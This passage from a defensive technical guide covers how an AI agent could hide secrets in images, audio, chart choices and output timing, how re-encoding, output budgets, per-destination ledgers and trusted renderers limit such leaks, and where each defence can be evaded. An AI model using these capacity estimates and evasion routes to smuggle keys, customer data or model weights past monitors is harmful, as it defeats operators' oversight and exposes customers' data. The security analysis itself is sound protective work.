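The researchers trained a system to move the box, and the accuracy of reading its original position fell from 100% to 0%, below the 25% expected by chance. A receiver who knew that the visible position was always wrong could rule it out and gain log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. If the system always moved the box from each position to its own fixed destination, the receiver could recover both bits. Moving the box to a position chosen at random from all four would remove the information completely. However, few operators could allow software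 to rearrange the objects in a customer's picture, and moving labels on a chart could make it wrong.

### Filtering sound

Metere's audio filter splits a recording into its component frequencies. It deletes those outside 20 to 20,000 Hz and those too quiet relative to the loudest one, then converts the rest back into sound.

The filter stopped both audio channels that Metere tested with it. The receiver's accuracy fell from 100% to 52.7% for tones above the range of human hearing, and from 99.4% to 51.1% for tones 60 decibels below the loudest part of the signal. Metere reports zero mutual information for both, so the excess over 50% may be chance. Even if the 52.7% accuracy were real, that channel sends 50 bits a second and could carry only about 190 bits in 30 minutes, which is less than one key.

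The filter's effect on sound quality is unclear. In Metere's published example, it left a three-note chord unchanged, but the clip lasts only 170 milliseconds and has no soft passages. Speech has quiet consonants, breaths and fading echoes, and the filter could remove some of them because it deletes everything far quieter than the loudest frequency. An operator should have people listen to filtered speech before relying on this setting.

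The upper limit of 20,000 Hz removes nothing from the example deployment's speech, which contains no frequencies above 12,000 Hz. The operator could choose a lower limit, such as 8,000 Hz, though the speech would sound slightly duller. This would remove any data between 8,000 and 12,000 Hz but leave data in the rest of the voice. More than half of EchoMark's short messages survived even at the sampling rate of a traditional telephone call, which cuts off everything above 4,000 Hz.

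Metere reports that the filter also destroyed the data in the audible tones tested, but makes no general claim about such tones. The result is hard to explain, since the same filter left the audible chord untouched. An operator shouldn't count on the filter to destroy data in audible tones.

Neural codecs are the closest equivalent of regeneration for speech. The strongest codec in Brulec and colleagues' tests left no watermark message intact. A codec's bit rate also limits capacity. If the operator passes all speech through a 6,000-bit-per-second codec, 30 minutes of speech can carry at most 10.8 million bits, a quarter of what one bit per sample would allow. Robinette and colleagues also applied their diffusion method to text hidden in audio, and describe it as the first deep-learning method to remove such data successfully.

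### Image order and average brightness

Some channels hide data across a series of images, so processing each image's fine detail doesn't affect them. Metere examined two, which use the order of the images and their average brightness.

The order of *N* different images, like the order of rows in a table, can carry up to log₂(*N*!) bits without any change to the images themselves. Four images can carry up to 4.6 bits. The example deployment's 200 daily images could carry about 1,245 bits, or almost five keys, if the agent controls their order and one receiver sees them all.

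Metere's remedy is to sort each batch by the images' cryptographic hashes, so that the receiver no longer sees the order the agent chose. Metere puts the remaining capacity at zero unless the sender can break the hash function. That is too optimistic, because a sender who can produce several acceptable versions of an image has some influence over where it falls in the order. It would be safer for software outside the agent's control to shuffle the images at random after the agent has finished.

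Sorting or shuffling also works only within a batch. If the operator releases the 200 images in 20 batches of ten, the agent may still choose which images go in which batch. That choice could carry about 810 bits, enough for three keys. Larger batches reduce this capacity but delay delivery. Pages of a report and screenshots of successive steps have to stay in sequence, so the operator should order them by page number or recorded time, provided the agent can't set those.

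Average brightness is harder to control because dark and light pictures may both be legitimate. Metere estimates that, without a defence, an image's average brightness can carry about eight bits. The proposed control adjusts each image to the nearest of a few permitted averages. With eight permitted averages, brightness can carry at most three bits per image (log₂ 8), or 600 bits a day for the example deployment. With two, it can carry one bit per image, or 200 a day, which is fewer than a key contains. As expected, a sender who used one bit per image still succeeded at both settings.

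This adjustment is much more visible than the reduction to 64 colour levels. Eight evenly spaced averages are more than 30 steps apart, so the software may have to lighten or darken an entire picture by about 16 steps. With two averages, the shift could be 64 steps or more. That would be acceptable for few photographs, and it could change the meaning of a chart that shows quantities as shades of one colour.

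The three-bit limit applies only to brightness. Two images with the same average brightness can differ in their main colour, their layout or the direction a person faces, and each difference can carry more data. An operator estimating an image's total capacity has to count these features too.

### Relying on a platform's compression

An operator might hope that the service delivering an image will re-encode it. *Stego Battlefield* tested whether hidden pictures survive being uploaded to X, Instagram and Facebook. The researchers hid harmless test pictures with DeepMIH, uploaded ten images to each platform, then downloaded them and tried to recover the hidden pictures.

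X and Instagram applied no further compression in this test, and the hidden pictures remained readable. Facebook compressed the images more heavily, and none of the ten pictures hidden in them could be recovered, though this result is still compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 26%. A sender can also adapt to the compression. When the researchers trained DeepMIH on simulated Facebook compression, the match between recovered and original pictures improved from 9.8 dB to 20.9 dB.

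The operator doesn't control any of these platforms, and each could change its processing without notice. It is safer to re-encode images before they leave and treat any later compression as extra protection.

*Stego Battlefield* recommends varying the compression at random, because a sender can design a payload to survive a fixed setting much more easily than an unpredictable one. Anderson's 2016 proposal relied on a similar variation. The compression also needs a minimum strength, because a sender can repeat data across many images and rely on the ones compressed least. If one image in ten were left unprocessed, those 20 images a day could carry 63 million bits at one bit per colour value, or most of a customer table. Metere's trials with randomly chosen colours show the same weakness within a single image.

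The operator should therefore choose a minimum strength that meets the target for residual capacity, apply it to every part of every image, and vary the settings only above that minimum. Software outside the agent's control should make the random choices, and the agent should not be able to resubmit the same picture until a mild setting comes up.

### Provenance marks

Strong re-encoding can also remove marks that identify a picture or recording as AI-generated. Petrov and colleagues write that the most reliable systems for tracing the origin of media, including those in the C2PA industry standard, combine signed metadata, fingerprinting and invisible watermarks. Meta AI, Adobe Firefly and Google's Imagen, which uses Google's SynthID system, already watermark their images.

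Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires marks of this kind. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output, in machine-readable form, as artificially generated or manipulated. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the deadlines as 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market on or after that date and 2 December 2026 for earlier ones. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Commission has published guidelines on these transparency duties. The Commission has also issued a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

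The three parts of a C2PA-style system cause different problems for an operator who wants to remove hidden data:

- **Signed metadata** is easy to replace. Re-encoding changes the file, so the old signature no longer matches, but trusted software can write and sign a new record afterwards. The record should have fixed fields, because free text would give the agent another place to put data.
- **Fingerprinting** doesn't conflict with re-encoding. A service computes a compact description of the picture and looks for a match in a database, so the file needs no added data. A good fingerprint still matches after moderate compression.
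- **Invisible watermarks** conflict directly. Processing gentle enough to preserve one robust watermark also leaves room for others, and a secret message can use the same kind of mark as a label.

An image can carry a second watermark alongside the expected one. A valid SynthID mark, for example, indicates that Google's system probably generated the image, but not whether somebody later added another message. An operator who preserves robust watermarks should therefore assume that each image can carry out at least as much hidden data as Chunky Seal can embed.

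The alternative is to remove the old marks and add a new one:

1. Trusted software checks the incoming file for known provenance marks and records what it finds.
2. It re-encodes the file strongly enough to destroy robust watermarks, and the operator tests this step against several of them.
3. It adds a new watermark and a new signed record stating that the content is AI-generated.
4. It checks that both are readable, and sends the new file without letting the agent alter it.

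This degrades the picture more than mild compression does, and the operator may be unable to restore another company's watermark if that company doesn't share the software that adds it. The duty in Article 50(2) falls on the provider of the generating system, and an operator should take legal advice before replacing that provider's marks. The agent must not be able to influence the message in the new watermark. If every image gets the same message, the watermark adds no capacity, but if the agent can choose a 256-bit identifier, it can leak a key of that length in each image.

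## Setting output budgets and using trusted renderers

Re-encoding leaves some room for hidden data in most files, so the size of a leak also depends on how many files the agent sends. An output budget caps how much an agent may send to a destination in a given time. One formula shows what a budget achieves:

days to leak a secret = size of the secret / (residual capacity per output × outputs per day)

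Suppose the example deployment re-encodes its 200 daily images, and tests with random payloads suggest that 1,024 bits, the size of Chunky Seal's payload, survive in each. The images could then carry 204,800 bits, or 25.6 kB, a day. The table compares this capacity with that of a large provider that sends a million images a day. The last column assumes one hidden bit per colour value.

| Secret | Example deployment, re-encoded | Large provider, re-encoded | Large provider, not re-encoded |
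|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 1 image | 1 image | 1 image |
| Customer table, 10 MB | 390 days | 2 hours | 26 images |
| Model weights, 1 TB | 107,000 years | 21 years | 2.5 days |

The 390 days it would take to leak the whole customer table are less reassuring than they look, because some records could leak every day. If the table holds 100,000 customers at 100 bytes each, 256 customers' records could leak daily. A partial leak of model weights matters less, because part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

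No workable output budget can protect a 256-bit key. A single re-encoded image can carry four such keys, so to keep one from leaking for even a day, an operator would have to hold that day's 200 images below 256 bits in total. Even that limit might not be enough, because an attacker who receives 200 bits of the key has only 56 left to guess, and specialised machines have been able to search that many combinations since the 1990s.

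Keys therefore need isolation and rotation. Isolation means that the agent never holds the key. Instead, a separate service logs in or signs things at the agent's request and returns only the result. Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule so that a stolen one soon stops working, within a day if rotation is daily.

### Secrets that compress well

The size in the formula is the size after compression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves can shrink model weights much further than companies normally do, because a thief can retrain a damaged model and doesn't need the compressed version to run efficiently, as a company does. The researchers compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens of text. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge,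 fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A larger model with much less retraining fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight.

A 14-fold reduction like the one for Qwen2-1.5B would cut the large provider's exfiltration time from 21 years to about 18 months. Without re-encoding, an attacker could exfiltrate the weights in less than five hours. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to resist compression, but this raised the cost of compressing it by only 3% to 10%.

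Their own estimate is for a 3.6 TB model. It assumes that the attacker has broken into the servers and collects hidden data through 200,000 customer accounts, and that a tenth of all output bits are payload. The times below are calculated from these inputs.

| Daily output per account | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
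| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The one-tenth share comes from research on text, and Brown and colleagues apply it to the other formats for simplicity. It is far too high for re-encoded images. If only 1,024 bits survived re-encoding, each image would add about 4% to the 24,000 bits hidden in the text, and the second row would be almost the same as the first. Text would be the main channel, so an operator who re-encodes images also needs a budget for text.

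In this model, each day brings another chance of detection. Brown and colleagues assume that chance is 0.1% a day, so an attacker who needs 16 years has a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs 188 days has an 83% chance. The model keeps the daily chance constant, although in practice a faster leak might be easier to notice.

### Counting bytes, files or hidden bits

A cap on bytes gives the strongest guarantee. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, so the operator can rely on the cap without knowing anything about steganography. But the cap has to be high enough for legitimate work. If the example deployment's re-encoded images average 200 KB, its normal traffic is 40 MB a day, so the cap would have to allow as much data as four customer tables contain.

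Counting files is simpler still, but a limit of 200 images caps how much data they can hold only if the operator also fixes their format and dimensions. Otherwise, each image can be any size.

A cap on estimated hidden bits can be much tighter. For the example deployment, it would be 204,800 bits a day, about 1,600 times lower than the byte cap. The estimate may be too low, though. Suppose an attacker has a method that gets 22,700 bits through each re-encoded image, which is the capacity of a channel whose receiver reads 55% of the bits correctly. The ledger would still record 1,024 bits per image, but the attacker could exfiltrate the customer table in 18 days instead of 390.

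The three caps work well together. The byte cap limits the damage if the estimate of hidden bits is wrong, and the hidden-bit cap slows the leaks that the estimate covers.

### A ledger for each destination

Metere describes a way to enforce a hidden-bit budget with a "leaky bucket" for each destination:

1. Each destination has a bucket of tokens, and one token pays for one hidden bit.
2. The bucket refills at a rate that the operator sets.
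3. A scanner estimates the most that a message could hide, and the ledger deducts that many tokens. For example, a block of *n* characters in base64, a common way to write binary data as text, costs 6*n* tokens.
4. When the bucket is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

Metere gives no refill rate and reports no test of the ledger itself. The scanner works on text, so an operator would have to decide how many bits to deduct for each image, such as the 1,024 measured after re-encoding.

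The size of the bucket determines how much the agent can send in a burst. Suppose the bucket refills at 204,800 tokens a day, enough for one image every 7.2 minutes, and holds enough for 20 images. An agent that works only during an eight-hour day could send about 87 images, fewer than half of the 200 it needs. To send all 200, it would need a bucket that holds about 133 images, or 136,500 tokens. The most it could send in any 24 hours would then rise from 204,800 bits to about 341,000, although the long-run average would stay the same.

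#### Delays and blocked work

The scanner deliberately overestimates how much data an output could hide, which is the safe way for a security control to err but inconveniences legitimate users. By the scanner's count, an ordinary 1 MB attachment in base64 could hide up to 8 million bits, or 39 days of the example budget. The operator would need a separate rule for attachments, such as rebuilding them first and counting only the hidden data that could survive the rebuild.

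Metere handles such errors by starting in an audit mode, in which the scanner records what it would have blocked but lets it through. In tests with this default setting, the monitor flagged every message containing data encoded in base64 but still delivered all the data. With full enforcement, the same channel carried no data. An operator should therefore treat audit mode as a short trial.

A reviewer can approve urgent files when the bucket is empty, but the ledger should still count them against the budget, because the reviewer can't see a hidden payload. Attackers may also try to use up the budget by injecting instructions that make an agent send worthless files until the monitor delays real ones. A sudden drop in a bucket should therefore trigger an alert even if nothing has leaked.

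Metere's strongest protection against signals in message timing adds further delay, because it releases messages at a fixed pace regardless of when the agent sends them. The delay is tolerable for a nightly batch of reports but much less so for a live conversation.

#### Splitting a leak

An attacker can get around a budget for each destination by using many destinations. If each of 600 addresses had its own full bucket of 136,500 tokens, the agent could send them a whole customer table before any bucket refilled. The operator therefore also needs a total budget for each agent, and preferably one for each source of confidential data, because several agents may be able to read the same table.

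Metere limits the size of the ledger so that an attacker can't overwhelm it with invented destinations. Once the ledger is full, refusing new destinations would be safer than dropping old entries to make room, because a destination that had used up its budget could return with a full one after its entry was dropped.

This problem is harder for large providers because anyone can open an account. Even with a budget of 1,024 bits per account per day, Brown and colleagues' 200,000 accounts could collect a customer table in under ten hours. The same accounts would need 107 years to collect 1 TB of uncompressed weights.

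Rinberg and colleagues recommend checking identities, so that one person can't easily open thousands of accounts, and quickly removing access when something looks wrong. They also propose a "one-in-one-out" rule that requires every message leaving a model's server to be a response to an outside request, so malicious code on the server can't start a transfer by itself. For an agent that sends scheduled reports, the operator could match each outgoing file to a job on the schedule.

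### Limits from the 1980s

The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, set numerical thresholds for covert channels in a section titled *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The guideline concerns computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy, where a program with access to secret files might signal to a program without that access.

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* classes a covert channel as "high" bandwidth above 100 bits a second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It treats channels below one bit a second as acceptable in most settings, and recommends that the system be able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* later explained the requirements to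 manufacturers and evaluators.

| Rate | Bits per day | 256-bit key | Customer table, 10 MB | Model weights, 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 8.6 million | 2.6 seconds | 9 days | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit a second | 86,400 | 4 minutes | 2.5 years | 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 8,640 | 43 minutes | 25 years | 2.5 million years |

The example deployment's re-encoded images could leak 2.4 bits a second on average, which is above the acceptable rate but far below the high one. Without re-encoding, at one bit per colour value, the images could leak about 7,300 bits a second. To get below one bit a second, the operator would have to cut the number of images from 200 to 84 or reduce each image's capacity to 432 bits.

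An operator shouldn't treat one bit a second as a safe rate for every secret, because a key can leak at that rate in four minutes. The guideline accepts that rate because closing slow channels could be very expensive and slow the computer for everybody. The audit requirement may be more useful today, because logging every image sent takes few resources and lets an operator work out afterwards how much could have leaked and to whom.

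### Bandwidth limits around model weights

AI companies have a strong reason to limit outgoing data, because the weights of a large model are much bigger than most secrets. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025), the company had put preliminary limits on data leaving the environments that hold its weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had already compromised much of the system would find it very hard to steal weights undetected.

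In its full report on these protections, Anthropic described the limits as more experimental than its other new controls, most of which followed established practice. Setting up the limits forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. The report also describes them as a step towards keeping model weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

Anthropic was still using the limits in 2026. In its February risk report, it listed them first among ten notable controls on model weights, and said it did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the next edition, reports that the limits remained on the list, but that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six.

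None of these documents gives a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take or assume that a limit is tight just because it exists. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives one reason for such secrecy: the company redacts its public plans partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

For the theft of a 1 TB model to take a year, a byte cap would have to limit output to 2.7 GB a day. A provider that sends a million images a day, at the 1.5 MB each that Brown and colleagues assume, sends 1.5 TB. Under a cap that allowed this traffic, an attacker could steal the whole model in 16 hours if they could replace the images entirely with model data.

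Brown and colleagues suggest putting the limit inside the company instead. The language model runs on one set of servers, and separate servers produce the images and speech that customers receive. If the language model's servers send only a 1,000-byte description of each image, a million descriptions a day come to 1 GB. Sending out 1 TB would then take 1,000 days even if every byte were stolen data, or about 72 days if that data were compressed 14-fold. This protects the language model but not the image generator, whose weights are on the servers with the heavy traffic.

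*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter version for text. The most capable model only answers questions, under a tight bit limit, and a less capable gateway model writes the full reply. Compressing the text would also allow a tighter limit, because ordinary language compresses much better than model weights.

### Rendering from supplied data

An agent that makes its own charts controls every pixel. A trusted renderer takes that control away. It is separate software that draws the picture or speaks the text from data the agent supplies, much as Lampson's customer could work out a bill from published prices. For a chart, the process could work as follows:

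1. The agent supplies a chart type, a title and the figures in a fixed format.
2. A checking program rejects anything that doesn't fit the format and puts the fields in a standard order.
3. The renderer draws the chart with standard fonts, sizes and colours.
4. A signing service signs the finished file, and the outgoing monitor lets it through without re-encoding.

The recipient gets a sharp chart, without the damage that strong re-encoding does to small labels. The agent can no longer hide data in the 3.1 million lowest-order bits of a 1,024 by 1,024 image, but it can still do so through the choices the format leaves open. The table gives estimates for these choices in a bar chart with 12 monthly figures.

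| What the agent can choose | Bits per chart | How to remove the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 16.8 million colours for each bar | 288 | Use standard colours |
| The order of the bars | 29 | Sort by month |
| Either of two plausible last digits in each figure | 12 | Take the figures from a database |
| One of 16 equally good titles | 4 | Use a template |
| One of four chart types | 2 | Set one type for each report |

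Letting the agent choose colours freely would be a serious mistake, because one chart could then carry a whole key. With standard colours and a fixed order, each chart can still carry 18 bits. If all 200 daily images were charts of this kind, leaking a customer table would take 61 years instead of 390 days, but the charts could still carry 3,600 bits a day, enough for 14 keys. Taking the figures from a database would reduce the daily total to 1,200 bits, or four keys. At that level, the information carried by the choice of which charts to send also starts to matter.

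Free text needs its own cleaning before it reaches the renderer. Metere's text filter removes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets and sorts the fields of structured data. In tests, these steps left no measurable capacity for hidden data in the channels they target. They are safe to apply to almost all output because they don't change what a reader sees.

Trusted rendering helps even more with speech than with charts. If a trusted program reads the agent's text in one standard voice, the agent can no longer hide data in the 43 million low-order bits of the example deployment's daily speech, or in pauses and pitch. It can still hide data in the wording, which could carry far more than the 450 bits a day estimated for simple synonym swaps. Brown and colleagues cite researchers who hid up to 5 bits per word. At that rate, the day's speech could carry 22,500 bits,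 or about 88 keys.

Another of Metere's programs replaces synonyms, contractions and passive sentences with one standard form. This cut the receiver's accuracy to 51.6% and left no measurable capacity, but the program can remove only the choices on its list. A language model could remove many more by rephrasing the whole text. Metere did not measure this option, which adds cost and delay, and the model could itself follow injected instructions. This option also lets the original text through if the model is unavailable, so an operator who depends on it for confidentiality should hold the text instead.

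Photographs and made-to-order illustrations don't suit this approach, so they still have to go through re-encoding and count against the budget.

#### What a signature proves

In Metere's design, the operator decides at start-up which signing keys to trust and which kinds of media each deployment may send, such as rendered charts or synthetic speech. These settings can't change while the system is running. For each file, the monitor then checks three things:

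- the signature comes from a trusted key
- the file is of a permitted kind
- the file's cryptographic hash matches the one in the signed statement

A file that passes all three checks goes out unchanged. The monitor processes every other file as suspect, and if nobody has set up the trusted keys, it processes all files this way. In a small set of tests, it correctly rejected files with missing or altered signatures, untrusted keys, the wrong hash or a media type the operator hadn't permitted.

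A valid signature proves which program produced the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program's input was free of hidden data. Metere lists screenshots among the media that a trusted tool might sign, but a screenshot tool copies whatever is on the screen, including a picture in which the agent has already hidden data. Signing that screenshot would exempt the hidden data from re-encoding. The same could happen with a chart renderer that accepts a logo or background image from the agent.

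Signed images also keep their order and average brightness, which Metere's system would otherwise restrict. The exemption is therefore safe only for renderers that accept simple data and leave the agent very few choices. Other signed files should still be re-encoded, and their signatures can serve as a record of where they came from.

#### If the renderer is compromised

A compromised renderer can hide data in every pixel and have the image signed. At one bit per colour value, the example deployment's images could carry about 3,000 times as much hidden data as the re-encoded ones, and the monitor would let all of it through.

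Metere reduces this risk by keeping the signing key in a separate process, so the renderer can request signatures but can't copy the key. Each key lasts only until the renderer restarts, and every signature can be traced to the person or system that launched the job. Metere acknowledges that a compromised renderer can still request signatures while it runs. Restarting the renderer every hour would limit a leak to about eight images, or 3.3 MB, as long as each restart loads a clean copy of the program, but the first image would be enough to leak a secret as short as a cryptographic key.

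Limiting the renderer's input offers better protection. Suppose the renderer has no network connection and no access to confidential data, and accepts at most 500 bytes per chart. Even if it is fully compromised, it can't leak secrets it never receives. Apart from signals in the timing of requests, 200 charts a day could leak at most 100 KB, so leaking a customer table would take at least 100 days.

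This conflicts with the advice to take a chart's figures from a database, because a renderer that can query the customer database could leak confidential data from it. The operator can resolve the conflict by using a third program to look up the 12 figures and pass only those to the renderer. The third program needs access to confidential data, but it never produces an image, and its output is short enough to check against the database.
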